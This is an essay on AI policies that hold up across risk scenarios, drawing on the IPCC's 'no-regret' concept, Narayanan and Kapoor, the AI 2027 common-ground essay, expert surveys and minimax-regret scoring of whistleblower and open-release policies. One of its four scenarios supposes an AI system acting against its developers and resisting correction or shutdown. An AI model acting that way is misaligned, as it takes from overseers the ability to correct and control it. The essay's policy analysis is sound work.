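# AI policies that hold up whichever risk materialises: whistleblower protection, rules on open release and other measures

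## What it means for a policy to hold up across AI risks

AI policy is the set of laws, standards and public programmes through which governments try to secure the benefits of artificial intelligence and limit its harms. Legislators have to write it while their advisers, all of whom may be competent and well informed, disagree about what those harms will be. One adviser expects criminals to use AI systems to attack banks and hospitals, another expects a future system to escape its developer's control, and a third thinks both fears distract from discrimination and lost jobs.

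The disagreement matters partly because a single rule often does not serve everybody. One example is a law that requires a licence to build or distribute powerful models. If loss of control is the real danger, the law helps by leaving the government only a few companies to watch. If it is not, the law shelters those companies from competition and leaves everyone else dependent on them. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the general point that defences against one set of risks might make another set worse.

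Legislators also cannot simply wait for experts to settle the matter. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, warn that by the time anyone properly understands what AI systems can do, it may be too late to intervene effectively. They compare this to closing borders in a pandemic, which does the most good early, when officials know least. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that experts will ever settle the matter, because they think the camps differ in worldview and more evidence is unlikely to bring them together.

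This makes measures appealing if they would be worth having whichever adviser is right. Politicians and researchers claim this of many proposals, and the claim is stronger than it sounds.

### Four scenarios

A threat model describes who or what causes a harm, by what steps, and to whom. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) observes that current prevention policy rests on a fairly small number of specific threat models. This policy implicitly assumes that officials can identify new threats, rank them accurately and find a suitable response before any harm occurs. The paper questions this assumption, partly because experts' estimates of how fast AI will advance differ by orders of magnitude.

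Four broad scenarios cover most of what the advisers fear.

- Misuse by outsiders: people with no tie to the developer use an AI system to do harm. A fraudster, for example, has it read social media profiles, pick out employees of a large company and write each of them a convincing email.
- Loss of control over a system: an AI system acts against the intentions of its developer and users, and they cannot correct it or shut it down.
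- Concentration of power: a company, a faction or a government uses AI to gain a hold over other people that courts, elections and competitors can no longer loosen.
- AI as an ordinary technology with ordinary harms: AI spreads through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and brings accidents, entrenched bias, worse working conditions and a weaker press.

"Ordinary" here does not mean mild. In a later piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that "normal" means neither mundane nor predictable, and note that the popularity of AI companions surprised most observers. They also count concentration of power among the harms of an ordinary technology, but it deserves a separate scenario because some remedies for the other dangers, such as licensing, can increase it. The four scenarios can also occur together, and a country might well face two in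 the same year.

There are no agreed probabilities for the risks from AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, calls many aspects of the technology's development "deeply uncertain". In the technical sense, deep uncertainty means that the parties cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that links actions to results. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024) reports that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), through which governments commission assessments of climate research, adds that the parties may also disagree about how to value the outcomes. All of these disagreements occur in AI policy. Advisers dispute how likely a catastrophe is and whether licensing would prevent one or invite one. Even if they knew the odds, they would still dispute how much weight human extinction should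 carry against a certain loss of liberty today.

### Where "no-regret" comes from

Climate policy faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when governments had to decide what to do about greenhouse gases while many details of the science and most of the economics were unsettled. Some measures appealed even to people who doubted the risk. Insulating a building, for example, cuts the heating bill and the soot in the neighbourhood. If the savings cover the cost, insulation is worthwhile whatever the owner thinks about climate change.

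The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* on the economics of climate change, from its 1995 assessment, called such measures "no regrets", also known as "measures worth doing anyway". It defined them as measures whose benefits, such as lower energy costs and less local pollution, equal or exceed their cost to society, even without counting the benefits of climate mitigation. The 2001 glossary of the IPCC's *Working Group III* describes a no-regrets policy as one that would bring net social benefits whether or not the climate is changing, and the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) kept that wording almost unchanged.

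This definition is demanding because it counts costs, and analysts did not always follow it. In the main text of the 2001 report, the IPCC's Working Group III complained that most costing studies had left out some of the external costs and the costs of putting a policy into effect. Leaving out the cost of inspectors, for example, can make a measure look free.

The result also depended on the assumed baseline. Studies built up from engineering detail mostly assumed that the economy was wasting energy, so they sometimes found emissions cuts that paid for themselves. Studies built down from models of the whole economy assumed that it was already efficient, so every cut had to cost something. The disagreement was more about the baseline than about any particular technology. Anyone who calls an AI policy no-regret should likewise state what existing law already requires and what companies already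 do voluntarily.

If a measure is worth taking anyway, why has nobody taken it? According to the IPCC, such "no-regrets" options exist only where markets or institutions fail, for instance because people lack information or face misleading prices, and only where a government can correct the failure for less than the correction is worth. Even then, a measure that benefits society as a whole can leave some people worse off, including those with the most political influence. The IPCC noted that phasing out fuel subsidies could cut emissions and raise real incomes, but that governments often keep the subsidies for social and distributional reasons.

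The climate test checks whether a measure is still worthwhile without the benefit of averting one disputed threat. AI policy has several disputed threats, and a measure that relieves one may aggravate another. A licensing law may do real damage if its premises are false, whereas loft insulation does not make the climate warmer if the sceptics are wrong. The test therefore has to be applied to each scenario separately, and a no-regret measure in AI policy is one that leaves people better off than present practice, costs included, in every scenario considered.

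The IPCC mentioned a broader definition that the climate literature had not taken up. Under it, a no-regrets policy would also have to avoid closing off even better outcomes later, through lock-in or irreversible steps. This condition matters a good deal for AI because a government cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied, even though it can repeal a statute.

### Three claims that sound alike

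Advocates who say that a policy "works whatever happens" may mean any of three things. The no-regret claim is that the policy beats present practice in every scenario. The weaker claim, that the policy is robust, is that it does acceptably well across many scenarios, though it may be best in none and slightly harmful in some. Advocates may also mean only that the policy does best on average when the scenarios are weighted by probability.

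An example with invented numbers shows how much these claims can differ. Suppose present practice scores zero in every scenario and a legislator could accept a loss of up to 2 points.

| | Misuse | Loss of control | Concentration of power | Ordinary technology | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure A | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Measure B | +4 | −1 | +3 | +2 | +2 |
| Measure C | +10 | −8 | +6 | +4 | +3 |

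Only A is a no-regret measure. B is robust because its one loss is tolerable. C has the best average but is a disaster if control fails.

If the probability of loss of control varies and the other three scenarios share the remainder equally, C has the highest average when that probability is below about 34 per cent, B when it is between 34 and 50 per cent, and A when it is above 50 per cent. Two advisers could therefore accept every score in the table and still recommend opposite measures, because one puts the probability of loss of control at 10 per cent and the other at 60 per cent. They could still agree that A beats present practice in every scenario, since that claim depends on the scores being right but not on the probabilities.

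Choosing A for that security means achieving much less than C would have in three of the four scenarios. Analysts define an option's regret in a scenario as the difference between its result and that of the best available option, so a "no-regret" measure can have high regret in this technical sense. The label means only that the measure improves on present practice, and a one-point improvement in a catastrophic scenario still leaves the outcome catastrophic.

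### Narayanan and Kapoor's grouping

The best-known attempt to sort AI policies in this way is in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor. They think AI will behave like earlier general-purpose technologies, and they reject the view that it is an emerging superintelligence, a system whose abilities far exceed those of people. They concede that they might be wrong, and much of the essay's last part discusses what a government should do given that possibility.

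They argue that the government should not seek a compromise between the two camps. Some measures, such as making developers more transparent, help on either view and need no compromise, though the government still has to balance industry's interests against everyone else's. Other measures conflict with each other, and a halfway version would resolve nothing.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue against choosing policies by expected value. Under that method, an outcome with value U and a 10 per cent chance of occurring counts as 0.1 × U, the gains and losses are added up for each policy, and the policy with the highest total is chosen. They object that the probabilities are unreliable. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from a long record of similar crashes, and a poker player can work out the odds from the composition of the deck. For an AI catastrophe there is neither a useful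 class of past cases nor a precise model, so the available probabilities are forecasters' personal judgments, which often differ by orders of magnitude. The consequences of each policy are no better known, and it is unclear even whether they would be good or bad. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, makes the case against using these probabilities at greater length.

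They offer two criteria in place of the calculation. The first, value pluralism, means preferring policies that people with very different values can accept, and avoiding restrictions on freedom that those people could reasonably reject. It rests on a principle of liberal democracy, that the state should not limit liberty because of controversial beliefs. The second, robustness, means preferring policies that remain helpful, or at least not harmful, if the assumptions behind them prove false. This is stricter than what planners usually mean by robustness, since it rules out even measure B's small loss. It is close to the no-regret claim but does not mention costs.

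The policies they favour are all meant to build resilience, the capacity of a society or system to limit harm and recover from it, whatever the cause. They sort these policies into four groups.

1. Protecting the foundations of democracy in general, especially those that AI weakens, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
2. Building the capacity for later action: research on AI risks, transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, technical expertise in government, international cooperation and public understanding of AI.
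3. Interventions that would help whatever the future of AI: early warning systems, defences against known risks, incentives for defenders to adopt AI, legal protection for researchers, compulsory reporting of adverse events, and whistleblower protection.
4. Interventions that help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control: competition, including through open releases of models, wide access to AI for defence, and a variety of regulators in place of a single one.

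They call the first three groups "no regret" and hope people of all views will support them. They also recommend the last group, "cautiously" and for now, provided that governments get better at changing course.

Two of these entries attract most of the controversy and need explaining. A whistleblower is someone inside an organisation who reports danger or wrongdoing there. The law forbids employers to punish whistleblowers for certain reports, known as protected disclosures. In AI, the employers of most interest are frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Each law sets its own threshold for which companies count as frontier developers.

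In an open release, a developer publishes an AI model's weights, the enormous list of numbers that makes up most of the model and that the developer sets by training it on data. Anyone with suitable computers can then download, run and modify the model. Many companies instead keep their weights on their own servers and sell access, so that they can monitor customers, refuse requests and withdraw the product. Open release lets researchers examine the model freely and small firms build on it, but the developer can no longer supervise its use or take it back. Much of the debate is about marginal risk, meaning how much risk a release adds, given what people can already do with existing models and tools.

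The grouping is less well argued than its influence might suggest. Whistleblower protection and the other policies in its group are labelled as helping regardless, but the list gives no separate reasoning for each. Some placements are also hard to explain. Incentives for defenders to adopt AI count as no-regret, but making AI widely available for defence does not, although the two policies could look much the same in practice. And someone who fears loss of control may object to a policy that puts more AI systems inside critical networks, whichever group it belongs to.

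The advice on the last group is hard to reconcile with the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that fostering open-source AI risks releasing a superintelligence that no one can control. This policy could be harmful if their assumptions are false, so it fails their own test of robustness. They can appeal to value pluralism, because a ban on publishing model weights restricts freedom on grounds that many people reject. But a government that fosters open-source AI is still betting that the bad outcome is unlikely enough, even if it declines to estimate the probability.

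Others share their distrust of the numbers but lean towards the opposite conclusion. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) agrees that governance cannot rest solely on probabilistic risk assessment. It emphasises the asymmetry of the possible losses and treats the uncertainty as a reason to keep monitoring the capabilities that loss of control would require.

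The grouping treats whistleblower protection as safe to adopt whatever the future brings, but open release as safe only if AI turns out to be normal. The reason for the difference isn't obvious, because the two have much in common. Whistleblowers share a company's knowledge of a hazard with outsiders, and open release shares the system itself. People defend both in the name of openness, and both weaken a few firms' control over a powerful technology.

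## Which measures win support from people who disagree about AI risk

The usual way to find candidate measures that hold up across several risks is to look for those that opponents in the debate would all support. If someone who expects superintelligence within ten years and someone who expects nothing of the kind both want the same law, the case for it may not depend on either forecast.

### Agreement between rivals

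The best-known attempt to find common ground dates from November 2025. In April of that year, two widely read accounts of AI's future had reached nearly opposite conclusions. They were Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* and *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, who expect AI to transform the world radically within a decade.

In July 2025 Larsen, Kapoor and the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop hosted by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. They looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. Carlini then drafted an essay from his conversations with both sides, and the others rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. Carlini, Kapoor, Narayanan and the three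 *AI 2027* writers published the result as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

The two groups disagree substantially about the long run. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen of *AI 2027* think progress will accelerate sharply once AI systems automate AI research. They expect this to lead to "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. At the time of the essay, their median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively. Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual change and think people will outperform the best AI systems in many jobs for at least 50 years.

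All six nevertheless want governments to require frontier developers to disclose their safety measures. They want independent auditors to evaluate systems during and at the end of training, and developers to explain in detail why they believe their systems are safe to use. They support stronger whistleblower protection and "safe harbours", which would protect independent researchers from bans or lawsuits when they test a company's models. They also think governments need enough technical expertise to follow the industry. They favour more research on alignment, the problem of training AI systems to behave as people intend, and oppose giving current systems autonomous control of anything critical, such as nuclear weapons or data centres.

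The essay contains no joint position on several of the most disputed policies, including licensing, liability, competition policy and a pause in development. The most important omission is open release, which Narayanan and Kapoor had cautiously recommended encouraging seven months earlier. The six agree that AI products should generally spread through the economy and that companies should publish safety incidents and test results, but neither point settles whether a company should publish a model's weights. The omission doesn't prove that they disagree about open release, but it means nobody can cite the essay for or against it.

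Their agreement is also less surprising than the distance between the camps suggests, because both sides think AI will behave like a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and neither expected it before 2029. So their advice for the next few years was mostly about the same world. They also write that they see many actions as "sensible in any possible future world", but they argue for this broader claim only briefly, and more for transparency than for any other measure. For example, they do not discuss whether an auditor could still detect misbehaviour in a system much cleverer than the auditor.

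### Agreement across risks

A survey can consult more people and ask them about each risk separately. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts about 27 measures. The experts specialised in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. The researchers selected them for recognised contributions to their fields, such as influential publications, and tried to include a range of countries and institutions. About 41 per cent worked in academia, 40 per cent in non-profit organisations and only 8 per cent (six people) in industry.

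The experts rated how strongly they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce each of four risks if providers of large general-purpose models adopted it. The four risks, taken from the EU's AI Act, were disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, CBRN harm, and bias and discrimination. The table shows the percentage who somewhat or strongly agreed, for the three measures that stood out most and three others relevant here.

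| | Critical sectors | Democracy | CBRN | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 91 | 72 | 91 | 70 |
| Risk assessment before deployment | 82 | 70 | 86 | 78 |
| Third-party audits before deployment | 79 | 62 | 87 | 79 |
| Whistleblower protection | 72 | 66 | 75 | 70 |
| Deploying powerful models in stages | 59 | 51 | 62 | 58 |
| Restricting a model's capabilities | 72 | 49 | 75 | 33 |

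Support for third-party audits ranged from 62 per cent for democracy to 87 per cent for CBRN. Support for whistleblower protection never reached 87 per cent, but it varied less than support for any of the survey's other seven priority measures. Whistleblower protection ranked joint seventh of 27 measures for critical sectors, joint fourth for democracy, joint tenth for CBRN and joint sixth for bias. It ranked highest for democracy even though its support was lowest there, because the experts had little faith in most measures for protecting democracy. It also had the largest share of strong agreement of any measure for democracy, at just under 40 per cent.

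The survey had no item on forbidding open release. The closest item was deploying powerful models in stages, which can include a trial period before a developer publishes the weights. It ranked 21st for critical sectors, 22nd for CBRN, joint 13th for democracy and joint 14th for bias. Despite these low rankings, more than half of the experts agreed that it would work in all four areas.

Three-quarters of the experts thought restrictions on capabilities would reduce CBRN risks, but only a third thought they would reduce bias, so the panel did distinguish between risks. Small differences deserve less attention, because each respondent accounts for 1.3 percentage points and a gap of four points is three people.

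The survey question's omissions are a more serious limitation. It assumed that the law would require each measure, that companies would carry it out well and that competent regulators would oversee it, which are the things most likely to go wrong. Respondents also rated effectiveness but not cost, so even 91 per cent agreement cannot show that a measure is no-regret. Loss of control was not one of the four risks, and concentration of power entered only indirectly, through damage to democracy. High ratings for all four risks therefore leave much of the range of scenarios untested.

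A panel like this may also approve of nearly everything, in which case we learn little from its approval of any one measure. In 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) asked 92 experts from leading AI companies, universities and civil society what such companies should do. The 51 who replied agreed, on average, with all 50 statements. For several practices, including third-party audits, 98 per cent agreed.

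Uuk and his co-authors partly avoided this by also asking the experts for their preferred combination of up to ten measures. The three leading measures each appeared in more than 40 per cent of the combinations. This is less impressive than 91 per cent, since each measure would have appeared in 37 per cent if everybody had chosen ten of the 27 at random.

No later survey repeats this comparison of measures across risks. The nearest is RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, a Delphi study, in which a panel answers questions over several rounds and can revise its views in between. In January and February 2025, 24 experts based in the United States judged 11 categories of legal and policy measures. They expressed limited optimism about whether most were feasible or desirable, and grew more sceptical with each round. The study had a different panel and different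 measures from the 2024 survey, and it focused on catastrophes, so the two results do not contradict each other. However, experts could easily judge measures more favourably when they can assume a competent regulator than when they must consider whether one will exist.

*Governing rapid technological change* (2025) used a method better suited to exposing false agreement. The study asked 29 European experts in mid-2024 whether proposals were feasible and, separately, whether they were desirable. It used the first round to find the issues on which the panel disagreed most. A legislator can learn more from separate answers than from a single approval rating, because a measure that everyone wants but nobody thinks possible needs different treatment from one that is easy but unpopular.

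The largest recent panel was a Delphi study of 272 experts, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). According to MIT's summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk carry at least a 10 per cent probability of catastrophic outcomes within five years if current trends continue. If they are even roughly right, a government has good reason to want measures that cover several risks at once. The panel ranked only the risks, so its results don't show which measures do this.

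### California's attempt at common principles

In September 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The same month he asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, to help the state find an effective approach. They published their advice in June 2025, with Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.

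The group took no position on any bill and did not choose between forecasts. It noted that some experts thought dangers such as AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control were decades away, while others thought society-wide harm could arise within months. Its eight principles are therefore general. Policy should balance benefits against material risks, draw on many kinds of evidence, get early design choices right and reward good safety practice. Companies should be more transparent, with help from whistleblower protection and outside evaluation. Governments should collect reports of harm after release and fit the threshold for each rule to that rule's purpose.

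Much of this is based on the idea of "evidence-generating policy". When experts disagree because they lack information, a government can adopt rules that produce the information and postpone more drastic decisions until it has some. Such rules suit people with different forecasts, since each can expect the new evidence to support their own. The rules assume there is time to wait, which someone who expects a catastrophe within months may reasonably deny.

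Bommasani and colleagues also come close to calling transparency a no-regret measure. They "strongly believe" that AI companies have not reached the Pareto frontier, the point beyond which more of one good thing must mean less of another. If so, companies could reveal more with little or no loss of security, privacy or trade secrets, provided that they take precautions such as reporting a vulnerability to the people who can fix it before making it public.

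This resembles the engineering studies in climate policy that assumed the economy was wasteful and so found savings that cost nothing. The California group does have some evidence about the baseline. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores major developers on what they disclose, gave them an average of 31 per cent on how they mitigate risks and 15 per cent on the effects of their models in use. These scores show that companies disclose little, but not that disclosing more would be cheap.

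Adverse event reporting, the proposal for reporting harms, has the strongest claim to work without a forecast. If the law requires reports of any material damage to life, property or finances, officials can learn about a danger that nobody predicted. But the group advises starting with a narrow, well-defined set of harms, because broad criteria in other fields have given regulators too many useless reports. Choosing which harms come first reopens the disagreement about threat models. To address this, the group suggests reviewing the criteria regularly and widening them as reports come in.

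More than 60 people and organisations commented on the draft. Some doubted that California had the expertise to regulate AI and warned that weak regulatory capacity could make its rules ineffective or even counterproductive. This objection is a problem for any no-regret claim, because a bad regulator may make a rule harmful in every scenario, even if the rule would always help under a good one. Other commenters raised the governance of open and closed models. The group acknowledged both benefits and risks of open models but treated policy on them as outside its remit. Open release is therefore missing from California's principles. It is also missing from the joint essay, and the 2024 survey touched on it only through staged deployment.

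### Why people might agree

Audits, incident reports, disclosure and whistleblower protection appear repeatedly in these sources, but the sources are not fully independent. Rishi Bommasani co-wrote both the 2024 survey and the California report. Narayanan co-wrote the joint essay and reviewed a draft of the California report. One consideration in choosing the survey's 27 measures was whether experts had recommended them for similar risks before, so the panel was partly judging ideas that its own profession already liked.

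The experts may still be right. If they agree because they have all read the same sound evidence, their agreement supports the measures about as much as that evidence does. But for most of these measures there is little direct evidence from AI companies, and Uuk and colleagues themselves call for empirical research on whether the measures work.

Cost is another explanation. Academics who recommend audits will not pay for them. Only six of the survey's respondents came from industry, so it included few of the people who would have to hire auditors, share confidential information and delay products. Companies have an interest in exaggerating these costs, but leaving them out understates what the measures would require.

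Some of the agreement probably depends on vagueness. In their joint essay, the six writers agree that governments should strengthen whistleblower protections, but they do not specify whether contractors count, whether an employee may report a danger that breaks no law, or who should receive the report. The California group treats the first two as open questions. An adviser could easily support stronger protections in general but oppose a specific bill.

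Opinion polls give a rough idea of how much changing a proposal can affect support for it. In *The AI Safety Majority*, a poll of likely American voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, support for AI oversight was 78 per cent under the most popular framing and 59 per cent under the least popular, which was national-security testing of the most capable models. That 19-point gap is large, though voters are not experts and the framings differ in substance as well as wording. Legislative proposals also differ in substance, so the comparison is still useful.

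People can agree about a problem without agreeing on any remedy. When the Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 350 foreign policy experts about AI in 2035, they disagreed about almost everything, but only 5 per cent expected domestic institutions such as courts and regulators to keep pace with AI.

Finally, people may support one measure for incompatible reasons. In the joint essay, all six writers say that rapid improvement of AI systems in secret would be dangerous. *AI 2027* predicts that a company that automates its own research will set off an explosion of capabilities, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect bottlenecks, such as a shortage of real-world data, to prevent one. They can all support a disclosure law in principle. But if the main worry is a secret explosion, the law must cover models that a company uses only internally, perhaps with reports every few weeks. If the main worry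 is harm to customers, annual reports on products already on sale might be enough.

They also agree that society needs controls on AI that work even if alignment remains unsolved. Narayanan and Kapoor think such controls will help to manage the effects of AI. The *AI 2027* writers accept this for weaker systems but expect the controls to fail as systems become superhuman, which is why they consider alignment so important. Their agreement therefore offers little guidance to a government dividing a research budget between alignment and other controls.

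### What agreement can establish

A measure can benefit from having supporters whose reasons are incompatible. Showing that it beats present practice in every scenario requires a judgment about each scenario, and different people can supply those judgments. If *AI 2027* is right that audits would help in the world it predicts, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that audits would help in the world they expect, then audits help in both, and neither side has to change its forecast. This is the best argument for looking for agreement between rivals, and it explains why support from two opposed camps can be worth more than a large majority within one.

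Agreement between people who disagree about AI risk suggests that a measure will hold up, but only in scenarios that at least one of them takes seriously and understands. A measure can please people who fear loss of control and people who expect ordinary harms, and still give a government new powers that a third group would fear. Both sides can also be mistaken about their own scenario. Agreement is better evidence when it includes people who would be burdened by the measure or who usually oppose regulation, since they have a reason to look for faults. A company's support for a rule that would expose its own failures is more persuasive than support from a campaigner who has wanted the rule for years. But a large company may welcome an expensive rule because its smaller competitors cannot afford it.

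Agreement among people with different views of AI can show a legislator that a measure has a plausible case on more than one of those views, and that a coalition might pass it and keep it. A coalition matters because a law that one camp imposes on another may not outlast the next election. Agreement does not establish the size of the benefit, the cost or the wording of the statute. It is also not permanent. *AI 2027* opposes giving current systems control of critical functions, but adds that handing over important decisions might make sense once developers have rigorously shown that a system is safe.

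Searching for consensus also favours mild measures. A policy that would prevent a disaster in one scenario but cause moderate harm in another will divide the camps and drop off the joint list, while one that achieves a little in every scenario will stay. A legislator who considers only what everybody likes may never examine the options with the largest effects. A policy on open release, whether to encourage, delay or forbid it, therefore belongs on the list of candidates, even though the camps have offered no common advice about it.

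## How to test a measure against several risks

Legislators can draw up a list of candidate measures from those that rival camps agree on. To judge whether a measure is "no-regret", or even "robust", they then have to estimate what it would do and what it would cost in each scenario. The arithmetic is easy, and most of the difficulty is in choosing the numbers to use.

### The procedure

The order of the steps matters, because it is tempting to choose the scenarios and the rivals after seeing which ones flatter the measure.

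1. Fix present practice as the baseline and give it a score of zero. The baseline moves as new laws take effect. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* notes that California's SB 53 has imposed reporting duties since January 2026 and that New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 2027. In those states, a new bill on incident reporting earns credit only for what it adds.
2. List the scenarios before scoring anything.
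3. Write down how the measure acts in each scenario, from the duty in the statute to the harm that no longer happens. If nobody can write such a chain for a scenario, the measure has no benefit there.
4. Subtract the costs in each scenario, including inspectors' salaries, delayed products, leaked secrets and any new power that a government might abuse.
5. Compare the result with rival options. One of them is always to leave things as they are.
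6. Vary the assumptions and see which changes alter the choice.

Two examples show what each step contributes. Their scores are invented, so they illustrate the method and are not evidence about either policy.

### A whistleblower law

Suppose analysts score the net benefit of a law that protects employees of frontier developers who report dangers. They give it 2 under misuse, 5 under loss of control, 4 under concentration of power and 1 under ordinary technology.

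The scores might reflect that employees are sometimes the only people who have seen a system misbehave before its release, or who know what their executives are planning. Employees see less of how outsiders use the product, and customers, journalists and courts already discover many ordinary harms without their help. Real scores would need evidence about who reports and how regulators respond.

All four scores are above zero, so the law is no-regret, whatever the probabilities.

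Now suppose the analysts overlooked 2 units of cost in every scenario, perhaps the expense of investigating mistaken reports. The scores fall to 0, 3, 2 and −1, so the law is no longer no-regret. Even one overlooked unit would have ended that status, because the law would then have only equalled present practice under ordinary technology.

The label therefore depends entirely on the scenario in which the measure achieves least, however large its benefit under loss of control. Anyone defending the claim should study the measure's drawbacks most carefully in that scenario, which in this example is ordinary technology. Campaigners who worry about loss of control are probably the least inclined to do so.

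Legislators need not reject the law because it loses the label. It gains 3 and 2 in two scenarios and loses only 1 in another, which most legislators would consider worthwhile. To make that judgement precise, they need a way to compare an option's losses with the gains they would miss by rejecting it.

### Regret in symbols and in words

Let C be the set of options, S the set of scenarios, and w(c, s) the net score of option c in scenario s.

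*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains that an option is weakly dominated if another option does at least as well in every scenario and better in at least one. Decision theorists agree that nobody should choose a dominated option, so these can be ruled out at once. Present practice is dominated whenever a no-regret measure is available. Choosing among the remaining options is harder.

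Regret, as before, is an option's shortfall from the best available option in a scenario. For option c in scenario s it is

R(c, s) = max over d in C of w(d, s) − w(c, s).

The best option in a scenario has a regret of zero there.

The minimax-regret rule selects the option c that minimises

max over s in S of R(c, s).

The analyst compares each option with the best choice in every scenario, notes its largest shortfall, and then picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes this largest shortfall, or regret, as the option's maximum distance from the optimal choice.

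Minimax regret can give a different answer from maximin, which ignores shortfalls and picks the option with the highest worst score. The whistleblower law with the extra costs has a worst score of −1, while present practice has a worst score of 0, so maximin favours present practice. But minimax regret favours the law, because its largest regret is only 1, under ordinary technology, whereas present practice has a regret of 3 under loss of control.

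Maximin has a strong bias towards doing nothing. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) considers a planner who knows how well off people are under the present policy and how many would prefer a new one, but not how much they would gain or lose. The planner cannot rule out that the new policy is worse overall, so maximin always keeps the present one, however many people prefer the new one. Minimax regret adopts the new policy if enough people prefer it. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), on the models economists use for climate policy, also finds that maximin decisions are often too conservative.

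Minimax regret can even favour bolder action. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) calculates the regret of each candidate climate policy in 100 states of the world and selects the policy with the lowest maximum regret. It reports that allowing for uncertainty about the models leads to faster emissions cuts.

### Three policies on open release

Open release is a harder case than whistleblower protection because the obvious policies help in some scenarios and do damage in others. Suppose a government can do nothing, encourage developers to publish model weights, forbid them from doing so, or require staged release, in which a developer widens access gradually and must pass tests before each stage.

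The table gives invented scores after costs, with the regret in brackets.

| | Misuse | Loss of control | Concentration of power | Ordinary technology | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encourage open release | −8 (14) | −4 (7) | 6 (0) | 5 (0) | 14 |
| Forbid open release | 6 (0) | 3 (0) | −6 (12) | −5 (10) | 12 |
| Staged release with tests | 4 (2) | 2 (1) | 1 (5) | 2 (3) | 5 |
| Present practice | 0 (6) | 0 (3) | 0 (6) | 0 (5) | 6 |

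The scores assume that encouraging open release gives criminals dangerous tools and makes a dangerous system impossible to recall, but also stops a few companies from controlling the technology. They assume that forbidding release has the opposite effects. Scoring policies this way doesn't test these assumptions against evidence.

Staging has the lowest maximum regret, 5, although it is not the best option in any of the four scenarios. It scores above zero in all of them, so on these numbers it is a no-regret measure. The two bolder policies are each best in two scenarios and worse than doing nothing in the other two. Under concentration of power, staging scores 1, while encouraging release scores 6. A legislator who compared staging only with present practice would miss that difference.

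Now add probabilities. An adviser who gives misuse, loss of control and concentration of power a 10 per cent chance each, and ordinary technology 70 per cent, calculates an expected value of 2.9 for encouraging release:

0.1 × (−8) + 0.1 × (−4) + 0.1 × 6 + 0.7 × 5 = 2.9.

Staging gets 2.1, forbidding release gets −3.2 and present practice gets 0. Encouraging release wins, although it had the largest regret of all.

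Minimax regret treats a scenario with a 10 per cent chance the same as one with a 70 per cent chance. This is an advantage if the probability estimates are worthless, but otherwise it discards information, and even a rough estimate may be enough to choose between policies. If the three dangerous scenarios remain equally likely, encouraging release beats staging whenever the ordinary technology scenario has a probability above about 59 per cent. An adviser who recommends encouraging release therefore has to defend only the judgement that the probability is above that threshold, not the exact figure of 70 per cent. However, if misuse turns out to be the real danger, encouraging release leaves the country 8 units worse off than doing nothing.

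Changing a score can matter as much as changing a probability. Suppose only large companies can afford the tests, so that staging slightly strengthens their position and scores −1 under concentration of power. Its largest regret then rises to 7, and present practice, whose largest regret is 6, becomes the choice. On these numbers, staging keeps its lead only if that score is above zero. The most useful question to answer is therefore whether testing requirements would entrench the largest developers. Researchers can study this, and they have a much better chance of answering it than of establishing the probability of a catastrophe.

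The table also assumes that a unit means the same in every column. Someone who thinks loss of control could end in human extinction might want to count each unit in that column several times over. Staging remains the minimax-regret choice if that column is multiplied by 10. Multiplying it by more than 12 makes forbidding release the choice instead, because staging's small shortfall under loss of control then exceeds the largest shortfall from forbidding release in any other column. Advisers who use the rule therefore still have to agree on how to compare very different harms, even though they don't have to agree on probabilities.

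### Robust decision making

A table of four scenarios and four options fits on a page, but nobody can fill one in by hand when a plan depends on a dozen uncertain quantities. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, developed robust decision making (RDM) for such cases. In *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) propose starting with a plan and looking for the futures in which it fails, without relying on a best-estimate future. The usual approach is to settle on a forecast and then choose the plan that suits it.

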